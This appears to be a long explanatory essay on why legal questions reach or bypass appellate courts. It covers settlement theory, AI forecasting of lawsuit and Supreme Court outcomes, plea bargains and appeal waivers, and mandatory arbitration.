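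This dispute matters for any court that receives too few suitable cases, because such a court may be tempted to write broader opinions. The judges who strike down one cleaning fee could add rules for painting, gardens and lost keys. That would settle more questions with fewer appeals, but the judges would be ruling on facts that nobody had put before them, and Post's objection would be stronger.

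The number of appeals needed depends on how many different facts matter to a question, how quickly circumstances change, and how much time judges can give each case. For example, five appeals about different fees and tenancies could improve the law more than a thousand about the same clause.

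## Would accurate prediction leave only novel questions to be litigated, or none?

Appellate courts learn most from disputes unlike those they have already decided, and accurate forecasts might bring them more of these. If a tenant and her landlord could use software to predict how a judge would rule, they could settle any dispute with a clear answer and leave the courts the questions that the law has not answered. But two people who agree on a forecast can also settle a dispute that raises an open question, so the same software might leave the courts with almost nothing to decide.

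### Closer cases, and fewer of them

The Priest–Klein model supports both predictions. When both sides forecast more accurately, only disputes very near the decision standard still go to trial, so there are fewer trials.

Suppose 10,000 deposit disputes lie evenly along a scale of cleanliness from 0 to 100, and the law requires a score of 50. As in the earlier example, settling would save the parties a third of the deposit. The number of trials then depends on the typical size of each side's error, σ:

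| Typical error (σ) | Number of trials | Range containing over 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About 620 | 30 to 70 |
| 5 points | About 310 | 40 to 60 |
| 1 point | About 60 | 48 to 52 |

A dispute exactly on the standard has a 22% chance of trial in every row. The total falls because fewer disputes are close enough to the standard for the parties to disagree about them. If neither side made errors, there would be no trials.

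This assumes that both sides' forecasts improve. If only the landlord has the software, models that assume one side knows more are better at predicting which disputes reach trial, and many of those disputes would not be close.

### Uncertainty about the facts and about the law

Better information can resolve a question of fact. If the tenant finds a video showing that the flat was clean, both sides will put her chance of winning near 100%, and the landlord will return almost the whole deposit.

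Now suppose both sides know that the flat was spotless, and the only question is the open one of whether the fixed cleaning fee counts as an "actual loss". The most accurate forecast may be 50%, and no further evidence about the flat will improve it. With the same costs as before, 60 euros each for a trial and 10 euros each for a settlement, the parties compare these results:

| | Trial, on average | Settlement at 150 euros |
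|---|---|---|
| Tenant receives, after costs | 90 euros | 140 euros |
| Landlord pays, including costs | 210 euros | 160 euros |

Each of them is 50 euros better off settling, and any payment between 100 and 200 euros would suit both. Any other shared forecast would also leave a range of 100 euros, because that is what they save together by avoiding a trial. If they agreed on 80%, for example, the range would run from 190 to 290 euros. If both sides believe an accurate forecast, it can therefore prevent a trial without resolving the legal question.

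The next tenant with the same clause would get the same 50% forecast and settle on similar terms. After 1,000 such settlements, landlords would have paid 150,000 euros, and no court would have decided whether the tenants were entitled to 300,000 euros or to nothing.

Some repeat players and test-case organisations would still pay for a ruling. How often other parties litigated novel questions would depend on how well software can forecast the outcomes of hard cases and whether both sides trust it.

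### How predictable are ordinary lawsuits?

Most research on legal forecasting covers supreme courts. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary American lawsuits while they were still pending. Its random sample consisted of 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 states. The cases began between 1996 and 2022, and their files contained 835,190 filings and court orders.

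A language model extracted information from each document, such as the area of law and the evidence mentioned. At each filing, a statistical model used only what was on the record so far to estimate the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Lera and colleagues trained the statistical model on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

The forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for guessing "settlement" every time. Forecasts that gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance were right 95–97% of the time, but only about one document in twenty received one. The model's most useful information was how often plaintiffs had won the most similar earlier cases. Such forecasts should be weaker in a novel dispute, which may have no close precedent, although the study did not test novel disputes separately.

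To separate easy cases from hard ones, Lera and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how evenly a forecast spreads its probability over the possible outcomes:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the forecast chances of a win, a loss and a settlement. H is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely.

They then compared the full model with a simpler one that used only basic information, such as the types of court and party. In the easiest group of documents, the two models' predictions differed only 3% of the time, and the full model was right in 90% of those cases. In the hardest group, the predictions differed 45% of the time, and the simpler model was right slightly more often. Details about the facts, the judge and the law firms therefore improved forecasts in cases that were already fairly clear, but hardly at all in the hardest ones.

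Further filings did not reduce uncertainty either. Among cases with the same number of documents, average uncertainty stayed about the same from the first filing to the last. Hard cases were hard to forecast from the start, and they took longer to end.

A case can be hard to forecast because the law is unsettled or because important evidence is missing from the court file. Lera and colleagues could not tell these two causes apart, so they could not say how many of their hard cases raised novel questions.

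Settlement was most common at low to intermediate uncertainty, where more than half of the documents came from cases that eventually settled. The share was about a quarter among the most predictable documents and about a third among the least predictable. The lower share among the least predictable fits the Priest–Klein model, since the parties may disagree most in those cases. But the model also predicts that the clearest cases will settle most readily, and they did not. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases are never seriously contested, for example because the defendant does not respond or the judge dismisses a hopeless claim.

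Lera and colleagues caution that part of this pattern follows from how they measure uncertainty, because settlement is one of the three outcomes in the forecast. A nearly certain forecast usually predicts a win or a loss, so few settled cases appear among the most predictable. The most uncertain forecast possible gives each outcome a one-third chance, which is close to the share of settlements they observed at that level. The study also counted a case as a loss for the plaintiff when the record showed only a dismissal, even if the parties had privately settled. The peak in settlements is therefore weak evidence about why people settle. Lera and colleagues propose repeating the analysis with a measure that leaves settlement out.

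The results on accuracy are stronger. Forecasts of this quality would mainly help parties resolve disputes that were already fairly clear, so appellate courts would lose few novel questions. But software could help parties settle a dispute without determining the answer to the legal question. A reliable estimate that the tenant had a 50% chance of winning would be enough if both sides believed it.

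### Forecasting the US Supreme Court

The Supreme Court is a harder test, because the justices often take questions on which lower courts disagree. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on the Court's decisions from its 2010 to 2023 terms, along with the lower-court rulings, written arguments and hearing transcripts. The model correctly predicted 82% of the outcomes in 56 cases from the 2024 term. Players on the forecasting site FantasySCOTUS got 76% right, and always guessing that the Court would reverse would have scored 73%.

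Stiglitz also checked whether the forecasts were calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. He sorted the model's forecasts of individual votes into ten probability bands and compared each band with how often the justices voted to reverse. The average gap was about six percentage points. He then used repeated simulations to turn the forecasts for individual justices into a probability of reversal for each case.

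These probabilities let Stiglitz test the Priest–Klein model in a new way. Most earlier tests relied on win rates, which can mislead because a 50% win rate could mean that every case was evenly balanced, or that half were hopeless and half were certain to succeed. Stiglitz looked at the forecast for each case before the Court decided it. Many forecasts clustered a little above 50%, and very few were close to certain either way. The average chance of reversal was about 65%.

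He attributes the Court's tendency to reverse to its preference for cases that the lower court may have got wrong. The cases it accepts would therefore tend to end in reversal even if the parties brought only evenly balanced disputes. He concludes that, with this adjustment, the results largely support the model.

But the adjustment is only an explanation, since Stiglitz did not estimate how much the Court's choices raise the average. Those choices might also account for much of the clustering, because justices who look for unsettled questions would hear many close cases even if the parties had not selected disputes.

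A poor forecaster could also make the cases look close. Someone who gave every case a 73% chance of reversal, the actual rate that term, would be well calibrated and would find no hopeless cases. Stiglitz's model did only moderately better, with an average squared error of 0.16 compared with 0.20 for this forecaster, where zero is perfect. As a better test, he suggests comparing the cases that reached the Supreme Court with those the parties left at the appeals court.

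The timing of the forecasts also limits their use in settlement. Stiglitz's model made its forecasts after the hearing, when the parties had already paid for most of the litigation. When he trained a version without the hearing transcripts, accuracy fell to 71%, slightly worse than he would have got by always guessing reversal.

Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four general-purpose language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every case the Court heard and decided on the merits in its 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual accuracy figures overstated the models' ability. Much of their success in predicting individual justices came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment, with little analysis of the case. The models also predicted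 too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

Human observers seem to have found the same term easy to predict. According to Nielson (2026), in *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court*, the Court decided almost every case as most observers expected, especially once the hearing had taken place. Josh Blackman, who founded FantasySCOTUS, wrote on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the Court had become more predictable because fewer votes were in doubt.

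A novel question can therefore have a predictable answer. Stiglitz's model was right about 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to issue its most controversial rulings. Many of those rulings split the justices along familiar lines. If the parties can predict the justices' votes, they can settle for close to the full value of the claim, or drop it, before any court has explained the law. Later litigants would then have the forecast without a court's reasons, which often matter more to them than who won.

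### Forecasting tools for the parties

Lawyers' own forecasts could be much better. Lera and colleagues cite studies in which litigants and their lawyers were overconfident, and parties who rejected settlement offers often did worse at trial. In theory, a neutral forecast could bring the two sides closer. An experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett, which Stiglitz cites, found that forecasts of legal outcomes do narrow disagreement.

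In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026), a non-profit that administers private arbitrations, announced the Resolution Simulator, a forecasting tool meant to show a party how an arbitrator might decide a dispute. The association said the result could help with negotiation strategy and might lead to settlement or mediation. The tool covers commercial and construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. In May, the law firm Dechert expected a June launch (*Arbitration*, 2026), but the association's product page, *Resolution Simulator*, gives August as the launch month.

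One party's lawyers upload the claims, evidence and legal authorities for both sides. The simulator identifies the main issues, which the lawyers can correct, and then produces a simulated decision with reasons. No human arbitrator takes part, and the decision is not binding. The simulator uses the same reasoning as the AAA's AI Arbitrator, which drafts real awards for a human arbitrator to review. The AAA trained that system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

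This differs from the shared, accurate forecast that the theory assumes. The tool is designed for one party, so that party also presents the opponent's case and may leave out the opponent's best evidence or arguments. The opponent may never see the result and would have reason to distrust it. The AAA's announcement and product page give no figures for how often simulated decisions match real ones.

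Other products also serve one side at a time. Aavalynx sells dispute-analysis software to companies, law firms and litigation funders, according to Tech.eu's *Legal AI startup Aavalynx raises £1.5M* (2026), which describes the software as a way for companies to intervene earlier in disputes. Lera and colleagues warn that if forecasts turn out to be most accurate in routine cases, the forecasts may strengthen businesses that sue large numbers of people who have no lawyers. They suggest giving both sides access as one remedy.

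Forecasts can also lead to more litigation. Law firms for plaintiffs use AI to find cases likely to produce large jury awards, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026). Better selection could make it worthwhile to bring smaller claims that lawyers used to turn away. Inaccurate AI advice may also increase litigation. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain that clients who use AI come to them with unrealistic expectations, which makes cases harder to settle. These practitioner reports don't show whether AI has raised or lowered the total number of trials, but they fit the theory that a forecast reduces litigation only if it brings the two sides closer together.

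### Can forecasts hold back the law?

Some scholars welcome a future with much less legal uncertainty. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor in Toronto, calls it the "legal singularity". In their 2023 book of that name, he and Abdi Aidid expect predictive technology to help people better understand their rights and obligations in real time. People could then obey the law more easily and avoid many disputes. Courts would have more time for the difficult cases that remained.

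David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach are less optimistic. In a 2021 article, which Stiglitz quotes, they worry that prediction will gradually cause the legal system to lose its "flexibility, its adaptive capacity, and its dialogic core". Prediction software learns from past rulings, so it may discourage people from bringing claims that would have changed the law.

Suppose the software gives a tenant a 10% chance of persuading a judge to abandon an old rule. She would spend 60 euros on a trial to win 30 euros on average, so she drops the claim. But if 20 tenants brought similar claims before different judges, each with an independent 10% chance, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would win. Judges influence one another, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, if every tenant drops her claim because of an accurate forecast, the old rule stays in place. The software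 would also have no new rulings showing that judges had become more sympathetic.

Stiglitz uses the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1954 that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. An 1896 precedent, *Plessy v. Ferguson*, had allowed "separate but equal" facilities. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case for the families, had doubted whether the justices were ready to overrule *Plessy*. Stiglitz thinks software trained on earlier decisions would probably have predicted that the families would lose.

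Marshall went ahead despite his doubts, and Stiglitz accepts that prediction would probably slow the development of the law without stopping it. A civil rights organisation may pursue an unpromising case for years because it wants to change the rule. Smaller cases may be in greater danger. Stiglitz argues that law probably adapts mainly through decisions that distinguish earlier ones. Few organisations would fund a test case over whether a ban on cleaning fees covers furnished flats, so that question is left to ordinary parties, who have more reason to follow the forecast.

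Forecasts could affect judges too. According to Stiglitz, Chief Justice John Roberts said in March 2026 that going against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". If judges did defer to forecasts, a tenant who went to court despite a forecast that she would lose would find it even harder to change the rule.

Courts can partly control how accurate the software becomes. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., names the judges for a case about two months before the hearing, a practice it adopted partly in the hope that more parties would settle. Stiglitz points out that courts could instead withhold the names until the day of the hearing. They could also publish unsigned opinions or stop publishing dissents, which would give software less information about individual judges. But lawyers and the public would lose the same information, and hiding how judges vote could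 change how they decide.

Stiglitz suggests that if accurate prediction led more parties to settle, courts would publish fewer reasoned decisions and the software would have worse data to learn from. Its forecasts might then become less reliable, so parties would misjudge more cases and some of the litigation would return. As in the model of litigation cycles, it would return only where the amount in dispute was large enough to justify a trial.

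## How do guilty pleas and appeal waivers keep criminal law questions from appellate courts?

American criminal cases that settle usually do so through a plea bargain, in which the defendant pleads guilty and the prosecutor drops some charges or supports a lighter sentence in return. As in a civil settlement, both sides avoid the cost of a trial, but a prosecutor can also respond to a refusal by adding charges that carry a longer sentence. By pleading guilty, the defendant gives up most legal arguments about the case. Many agreements also include an appeal waiver, a promise not to appeal that covers most of the remaining arguments.

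### What a guilty plea gives up

Suppose police copy the location history from a driver's car without a warrant, and no appellate court has decided whether they need one. The history links him to a drug sale, and federal prosecutors charge him with trafficking. He asks the judge to exclude the evidence because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the judge refuses. The driver cannot appeal that ruling until after he is convicted, although the prosecution could have appealed immediately if the judge had excluded the evidence.

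The prosecutor then offers him a deal with a four-year sentence. If he refuses, a jury is certain to convict him, and he will serve twelve years unless an appellate court rules the search unlawful, which would free him. His lawyer puts the chance of that at 50%, so he would serve six years on average if he went to trial and appealed. He should take the deal unless his chance of winning the appeal is above two-thirds.

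A defendant who pleads guilty loses, by law, the argument that the police searched his car unlawfully, even if the plea agreement never mentions it. Klein, Remis and Elm explain in *Waiving the Criminal Justice System* that the Supreme Court treats an admission of guilt in open court as a break from everything before it, so earlier violations of the defendant's rights stop mattering unless they are inconsistent with his guilt. He can be guilty even if the search was unlawful. He also gives up the trial itself, including the rights to a jury and to question the witnesses against him.

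A guilty plea alone leaves some appeals open. The driver could still argue that he did not understand the charge or that the judge made a mistake in sentencing him. In *Class v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court also let a defendant who had pleaded guilty argue on appeal that the statute he was convicted under was unconstitutional. His plea agreement did not waive this challenge. The trial judge had mistakenly told him that he was giving up his right to appeal the conviction, but the Court held that he did not waive the right by going along with this.

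Federal defendants can sometimes preserve a question for appeal through a conditional plea. The driver would plead guilty but reserve the right to appeal the ruling on the search, and he could withdraw his plea if he won. With the same four-year sentence and a 50% chance on appeal, he would serve two years on average. The question would reach the appellate court without a trial.

But the judge and the prosecutor must both agree to a conditional plea, and some states have no equivalent. Prosecutors handle many similar cases, so they have a reason to refuse when they fear a ruling would stop the police from searching thousands of other cars. How often they refuse for this reason is unknown. The question could also reach a court through a civil suit against the police. A guilty plea does not necessarily prevent such a suit, but few people convicted on good evidence are likely to bring one.

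### How many convictions come from pleas

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, 97.7% of the 66,662 federal cases in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* ended in a guilty plea and 2.3% in a conviction at trial. The cases are felonies and the more serious misdemeanours, according to the Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics*. The Commission collects data on people who are sentenced, so these figures exclude acquittals and dismissed charges. Klein and colleagues report that, of everyone charged with a federal crime in 2010, 89% pleaded guilty, 2.3% were convicted at trial, and 8.7% were acquitted or had their cases dismissed.

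The best figures for state courts are much older. Klein and colleagues report that 94% of state felony convictions in 2006 came from guilty pleas. Among all people charged with felonies in the 75 largest counties that year, 65% pleaded guilty and 4% had a trial that ended in a verdict. Most of the others had their charges dismissed. A later research review, *In the Shadows* (2020), reports that about 2% of federal cases go to trial, and a similar share of state cases.

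The threat of a heavier sentence helps explain these rates. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), a Kentucky prosecutor offered to recommend a five-year sentence if Paul Hayes pleaded guilty to forging a cheque for $88.30. When Hayes refused, the prosecutor charged him under a law for repeat offenders, and Hayes received a life sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the prosecutor's tactics.

The usual size of this "trial penalty" is disputed. Reason's *How the Right to Trial Became a Legal Fiction* (2026) quotes a defence lawyers' association as saying that federal sentences after trial are roughly three times as long as those after a plea for the same crime. But defendants who go to trial may differ from those who plead, for instance because their conduct was worse or they refused to testify against others. In *Sentencing Stats Show That the Trial Penalty Is Substantially Overstated* (2025),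 Hafetz and Allenbaugh use sentencing figures to argue that the penalty is smaller than people claim in the vast majority of white-collar cases.

### How common appeal waivers are

Federal prosecutors began asking for appeal waivers in the 1980s and 1990s. In the first large study, published in 2005, Nancy King and Michael O'Neill examined 971 randomly selected federal cases. They found that defendants had waived their rights to review in nearly two-thirds of the cases settled by a plea agreement. Three-quarters of those defendants had also waived collateral review, a separate challenge to a conviction that normally comes after an appeal. Waiver rates varied substantially between circuits and between districts within a circuit.

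Klein and colleagues later read 622 plea agreements in federal arson and robbery cases from 2006 to 2010. They counted 279 (45%) that waived collateral review and 147 (24%) that waived rights to obtain information from the government, in some cases including evidence that might help prove the defendant's innocence. The paper's separate percentages for arson and robbery are higher and do not fit these totals, so the exact rates are uncertain.

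For the same paper, Donna Elm, a federal public defender, collected the standard plea agreements from all 94 federal districts. Prosecutors in five districts demanded a complete waiver of appeals and collateral review, and those in 17 demanded no waiver. Most of the others asked defendants to waive both but allowed some exceptions. A defendant's chance of appealing his sentence could therefore depend on where he was charged.

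There appears to be no comparable count for more recent years or for state courts. Indiana's constitution promises "an absolute right to one appeal", yet its courts enforce waivers of the right to appeal a sentence, a practice that *"Unwaivering" Justice* (2025) criticises. Klepper (2026), in *SCOTUS Gives More Room for Advocacy in Appeal-Waiver Cases*, writes that in the federal Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, no issue comes up more often for lawyers appointed to handle criminal appeals than the scope of such waivers. He adds that no issue leads more of these lawyers to file a brief telling the court they can find no arguable ground of appeal.

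### What survives a waiver

A defendant who has signed an appeal waiver can still file an appeal. The prosecution must ask the appellate court to enforce the waiver, and may decide not to. Partly for this reason, the Supreme Court held in *Garza v. Idaho* (2019) that a defendant whose lawyer failed to file an appeal he requested can regain that appeal, even if he signed a waiver, without showing that it would have succeeded. The Court did not decide which exceptions to a waiver the law requires.

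The Supreme Court answered part of that question in *Hunter v. United States* (2026). Munson Hunter faced ten fraud charges with a combined maximum of 300 years in prison. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a transaction of $38,648.77, and agreed not to appeal his conviction or his future sentence. The judge then sentenced him for taking $488,352.25 in 26 transactions, including some prosecutors had never charged. This raised the recommended range from 15–21 months to 41–51 months, and he received 51. The judge also ordered him, after his release, to take any mental-health medication his doctor prescribed.

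Hunter appealed against the medication order, arguing that it violated his constitutional rights. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, dismissed the appeal because of the waiver. It recognised only two exceptions, for incompetent advice from a defence lawyer and for sentences above the legal maximum. Most other circuits also refused to enforce a waiver that would cause a "miscarriage of justice".

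The Supreme Court adopted this broader exception in June 2026, by eight votes to one. Writing for the majority, Justice Elena Kagan gave examples such as a sentence based on the defendant's race, a release condition that forbids pregnancy, and a sentence that an orangutan picks out of a hat. The government had argued that courts should enforce a valid waiver even in the orangutan example.

The exception will probably let few novel disputes reach appellate courts, because the mistake must be obvious and not one that "a judge could reasonably make". If no court has decided whether a certain release condition is lawful, a reasonable judge could usually impose it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, favours a wider exception that would cover almost any breach of a constitutional right that was "firmly established" at sentencing, but even that would not help a defendant who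 asks a court to recognise a new right.

The ruling has also left other waivers unsettled. In *Cedric Ray Jones v. United States*, Sotomayor (2026) pointed out that the ruling concerned appeals against sentences, whereas Jones had waived collateral review. In a murder-for-hire case, the Court told the Second Circuit to reconsider its dismissal of a sentencing appeal, according to Law360's *High Court Revives Murder-For-Hire Plea Appeal After Hunter*.

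### Which questions go unanswered

Guilty pleas do not stop all criminal appeals. The federal circuits received about six criminal appeals for every trial conviction in the year to September 2025, so most of these appeals must have come from people who pleaded guilty or from later proceedings, such as those over breaches of release conditions. Because a plea removes most questions about the evidence and the offence, appeals after a plea are probably mainly about the sentence, the plea or the waiver.

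Questions about the reach of an offence disappear because a guilty plea admits the crime itself as well as the underlying acts. Suppose a factory owner discharges warm, clean water into a river, and no court has decided whether heat counts as pollution under the statute. Once he pleads guilty to polluting the river, he can no longer argue that the statute does not cover heat. The Sentencing Commission's figures show how few cases in some fields avoid this result:

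| Type of crime | Federal cases | Convictions at trial | Share at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 25,119 | 75 | 0.3% |
| Drug trafficking | 16,222 | 343 | 2.1% |
| Fraud, theft and embezzlement | 5,080 | 186 | 3.7% |
| Murder | 405 | 102 | 25.2% |
| Environmental | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| Food and drug | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Antitrust | 18 | 2 | 11.1% |
| All | 66,662 | 1,563 | 2.3% |

Immigration offences make up 38% of the cases but only 5% of the trial convictions, while murder makes up less than 1% of the cases but almost 7% of the trial convictions. Antitrust defendants went to trial more often than average, but only two were convicted there, leaving few cases that might bring antitrust questions to an appellate court.

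These counts don't show how many of the cases that ended in pleas raised an unsettled legal question. Most immigration cases may involve settled law and clear facts, and courts can also interpret antitrust and environmental statutes in civil suits. Someone would have to read the files of cases that ended in pleas to find the unsettled questions, and no such study seems to exist.

The evidence on sentencing is more direct, because courts record the arguments they refuse to hear. King and O'Neill found that courts had used waivers to dismiss claims based on *Blakely v. Washington* (2004) and *United States v. Booker* (2005), in which the Supreme Court changed the constitutional rules on sentencing. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors describes a similar case, in which a court held that a waiver barred arguments about a law passed between the defendant's plea and his sentencing.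 The manual warns that broad waivers could lead to "guideline-free sentencing" and encourage "a lawless district court" to ignore the sentencing rules.

The Fifth Circuit never decided whether the judge could order Hunter to take medication. The Supreme Court then sent the case back without answering that question, because it prefers to review questions that a lower court has already considered. Even without a waiver, a court could have found the dispute premature. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in his dissent that nobody appeared to have prescribed Hunter a drug he objected to.

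### Are the waivers worth it?

The main argument for appeal waivers is that defendants get something in return. Thomas stressed that Hunter's plea cut his maximum sentence from 300 years to 30, and that his actual sentence was less than 2% of the original maximum. If he could keep the deal and appeal anyway, prosecutors would have less reason to offer one. The majority made a similar point when it refused to let ordinary sentencing errors cancel a waiver.

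King and O'Neill's findings partly support this argument. Prosecutors seemed to grant some concessions more often to defendants who signed waivers, and many waivers included limits that protected the defendant from surprises at sentencing. But some defendants signed unlimited waivers and appeared to get neither a lighter sentence nor a more certain one. These comparisons also cannot show what prosecutors would have offered the same defendants without a waiver.

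Waivers also save money and bring cases to a definite end. In 1971, the Supreme Court defended plea bargaining, arguing that a full trial for every defendant would require many times more judges and courtrooms. Klein and colleagues criticise several kinds of waiver but accept that most defendants are guilty of something and that a return to trials is not feasible. Thomas adds that an appeal is not essential to a fair criminal process, since federal defendants had no right to one for the first century after the founding.

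Gorsuch objects that defendants must bargain "in the dark" because they sign the waiver before they know the sentence. A defendant can accept the risk of a harsh sentence but would hardly expect an unlawful one. Prosecutors often present the agreement as a package and keep their own right to appeal. Gorsuch points out that courts refuse to enforce advance waivers of many other statutory rights, such as an employee's protection against discrimination. Thomas replies that a defendant who waives an appeal gives up only one procedure for enforcing his rights, not the rights themselves.

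Bennardo (2015), in *Post-Sentencing Appellate Waivers*, argues that waivers signed before sentencing remove important incentives from the process. A judge who knows that nobody can appeal has less reason to be careful, whereas Shavell expected appeals to make judges more careful. Bennardo proposes separate agreements after sentencing, when both sides know what an appeal is worth. That would be fairer to the defendant, but it might not help the law develop, because the government could offer the most to defendants with the strongest arguments, much as an insurer settles the claims most likely to produce an unwelcome precedent.

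### The comparison with automated rulings

A plea offer and an automated ruling could both keep legal questions from appellate judges by making it more attractive to accept a result than to contest it. The driver gives up an even chance of winning because the deal is better for him, and a tenant might accept a doubtful ruling on her deposit because an appeal would cost more than 300 euros. Accepting the result doesn't mean that either of them had a weak legal argument.

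But the driver is under much more pressure, because he risks eight more years in prison if he refuses the deal, while the tenant risks the cost of an appeal. She also knows the result before she decides whether to accept it, unlike a defendant who waives an appeal before sentencing. She keeps her right to appeal, so a single determined tenant could bring the question before a human judge. The 97.7% federal plea rate is therefore not a good forecast of how many people would accept automated rulings.

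The difference would shrink if a legislature penalized unsuccessful appeals or offered discounts to people who gave up the right to appeal. Under England's law on automatic online convictions, people who plead guilty already lose the usual appeal.

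## Does mandatory arbitration stop the law from developing?

Many American customers and employees give up their access to the courts before any dispute arises, because their contracts contain an arbitration clause. A criminal defendant who signs an appeal waiver, by contrast, already knows the charge. In arbitration, a private decision-maker, often a lawyer or retired judge, rules on the dispute in place of a court. Critics call arbitration mandatory when a company makes the clause a condition of the sale or the job.

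### How a clause takes a legal question out of court

Vincent and Liza Concepcion bought phone service that AT&T advertised as including free phones, but AT&T charged them $30.22 in sales tax on the phones' retail value. They sued over the advertisement, and their claim became part of a class action. AT&T asked the judge to order individual arbitration, which their contract required. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to enforce the clause, although California's courts treated such bans on class actions as unfair. The justices did not decide whether a phone can be called free if the buyer must pay tax on it.

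A customer in this position can start an arbitration alone or give up. AT&T's clause promised at least $7,500 to any customer who won more than the company's last written offer. This generous term gave AT&T a strong reason to pay a $30 claim in full before an arbitrator could rule on it.

When an arbitrator rules, the decision, called an award, binds only the parties. No later court or arbitrator has to follow it, and most awards stay private. California makes arbitration providers publish basic facts about consumer cases, such as who won and the amount awarded, but not the reasons. The regulator for American stockbrokers publishes its arbitrators' awards, but these usually contain no explanation unless both sides ask for one.

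### How little a court can review

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets a court set aside an award for corruption, bias, or serious procedural misconduct, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. Legal error is not one of the Act's grounds. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant had agreed that a court could correct the arbitrator's legal errors. The Supreme Court held that parties cannot add grounds to the Act by contract, though it left open the possibility of wider review under state law.

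Some courts also set aside awards that show "manifest disregard of the law", meaning roughly that the arbitrator knew the rule and ignored it. This ground does not help a party whose arbitrator gave a poor answer to an open question. The parties can agree to a private appeal before other arbitrators, but their decision sets no binding precedent either.

Federal courts may be unable to consider even these narrow grounds. John LaPaglia claimed that Valve, the owner of the Steam games store, had broken antitrust law and overcharged him for computer games by an estimated $3,266.72. The arbitrator combined his case with those of 22 other people, held a two-week hearing and ruled for Valve. In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed his challenge to the ruling without considering its merits. The court found that arbitrating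 a federal antitrust claim did not make the challenge a federal matter, and that he had not shown that more than $75,000 was at stake, as federal courts require to hear a dispute between citizens of different states.

He might have kept access to the federal court by suing there first. In May 2026, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties* that a federal court that pauses a lawsuit for arbitration may later confirm or set aside the award, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Affirms Continued Federal Court Jurisdiction Over Post-Arbitration Proceedings* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center's *Implications of the Latest Supreme Court Arbitration Case* notes that the rule is very different for cases that did not begin in federal court, or that the court dismissed instead of pausing. State courts can also review awards, and according to Valve, a Washington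 state court had already confirmed this award.

### Why private judges produce few precedents

William Landes and Richard Posner explained in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979) why a market for judging would supply too little law. A court both settles the dispute and states a rule for other people. The parties will pay for a settled dispute, but most of the benefit of a rule goes to strangers, as in a homeowner's dispute with her insurer, so the parties have little reason to pay an arbitrator extra for a reasoned award.

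Landes and Posner added that private judges may prefer to keep the law vague. If an arbitrator announces a clear rule on "free" phones, one side in every later dispute will know it will lose and will refuse to appoint that arbitrator. A vague standard gives both sides some hope of winning. This argument fits arbitration that the parties choose after a dispute has begun. A clause signed in advance commits them to arbitration, but they usually still have a say in choosing the arbitrator, so some of the incentive to stay vague remains.

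The theory is weaker where the same firms deal with each other repeatedly, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. Members of a trade association may gain enough from clear rules to pay for them. A phone company also faces the same legal question repeatedly, but it can settle or rewrite its contract, and its customers rarely return with another dispute.

### Has the law frozen?

Charles Knapp, a contracts scholar, warned in *Taking Contracts Private* (2002) that arbitration was removing the disputes that judges use to keep contract law up to date. Myriam Gilles argued in *The Day Doctrine Died* (2016) that arbitration clauses combined with bans on class actions could end the development of legal doctrine across whole fields, including much of consumer and employment law.

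Arbitration clauses are common. Alexander Colvin's *The Growing Use of Mandatory Arbitration* (2018), based on a survey of employers, estimated that these clauses covered 56% of non-union employees in the private sector, or about 60 million people. The share was about 2% in 1992. Imre Szalai found in 2019 that 81 of the 100 largest American companies, counting their subsidiaries, had used arbitration clauses with consumers.

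Few employees covered by mandatory arbitration reach an arbitrator. In *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* (2018), Cynthia Estlund, a law professor at New York University, compared the roughly 5,000 employment arbitrations a year with the number expected if covered employees brought claims as often as other employees sue. She concluded that more than 98% of the expected claims were missing.

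Estlund's estimate assumes that employees with and without arbitration clauses would otherwise behave alike. They may not, since large employers use the clauses more often and may handle more complaints internally. Some disputes also settle before anyone files them. But even if covered employees had only a quarter as many claims to bring as Estlund assumed, over 90% of those claims would still be missing.

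The law can still develop when arbitration keeps many claims out of court, however. If 56% of non-union private employees are covered by arbitration clauses, tens of millions are not, and they can sue under the same discrimination and wage statutes. Government agencies can also sue, because they never signed the clause. One appeal by an uncovered employee can settle a question for everyone, so employment law as a whole is unlikely to stop developing. The danger is greater where nearly every company in an industry uses a clause, or where a practice exists only at companies that do. LaPaglia's two-week hearing, for instance, was about the conduct of one company with an unusual market position, and the award sets no precedent for anyone else.

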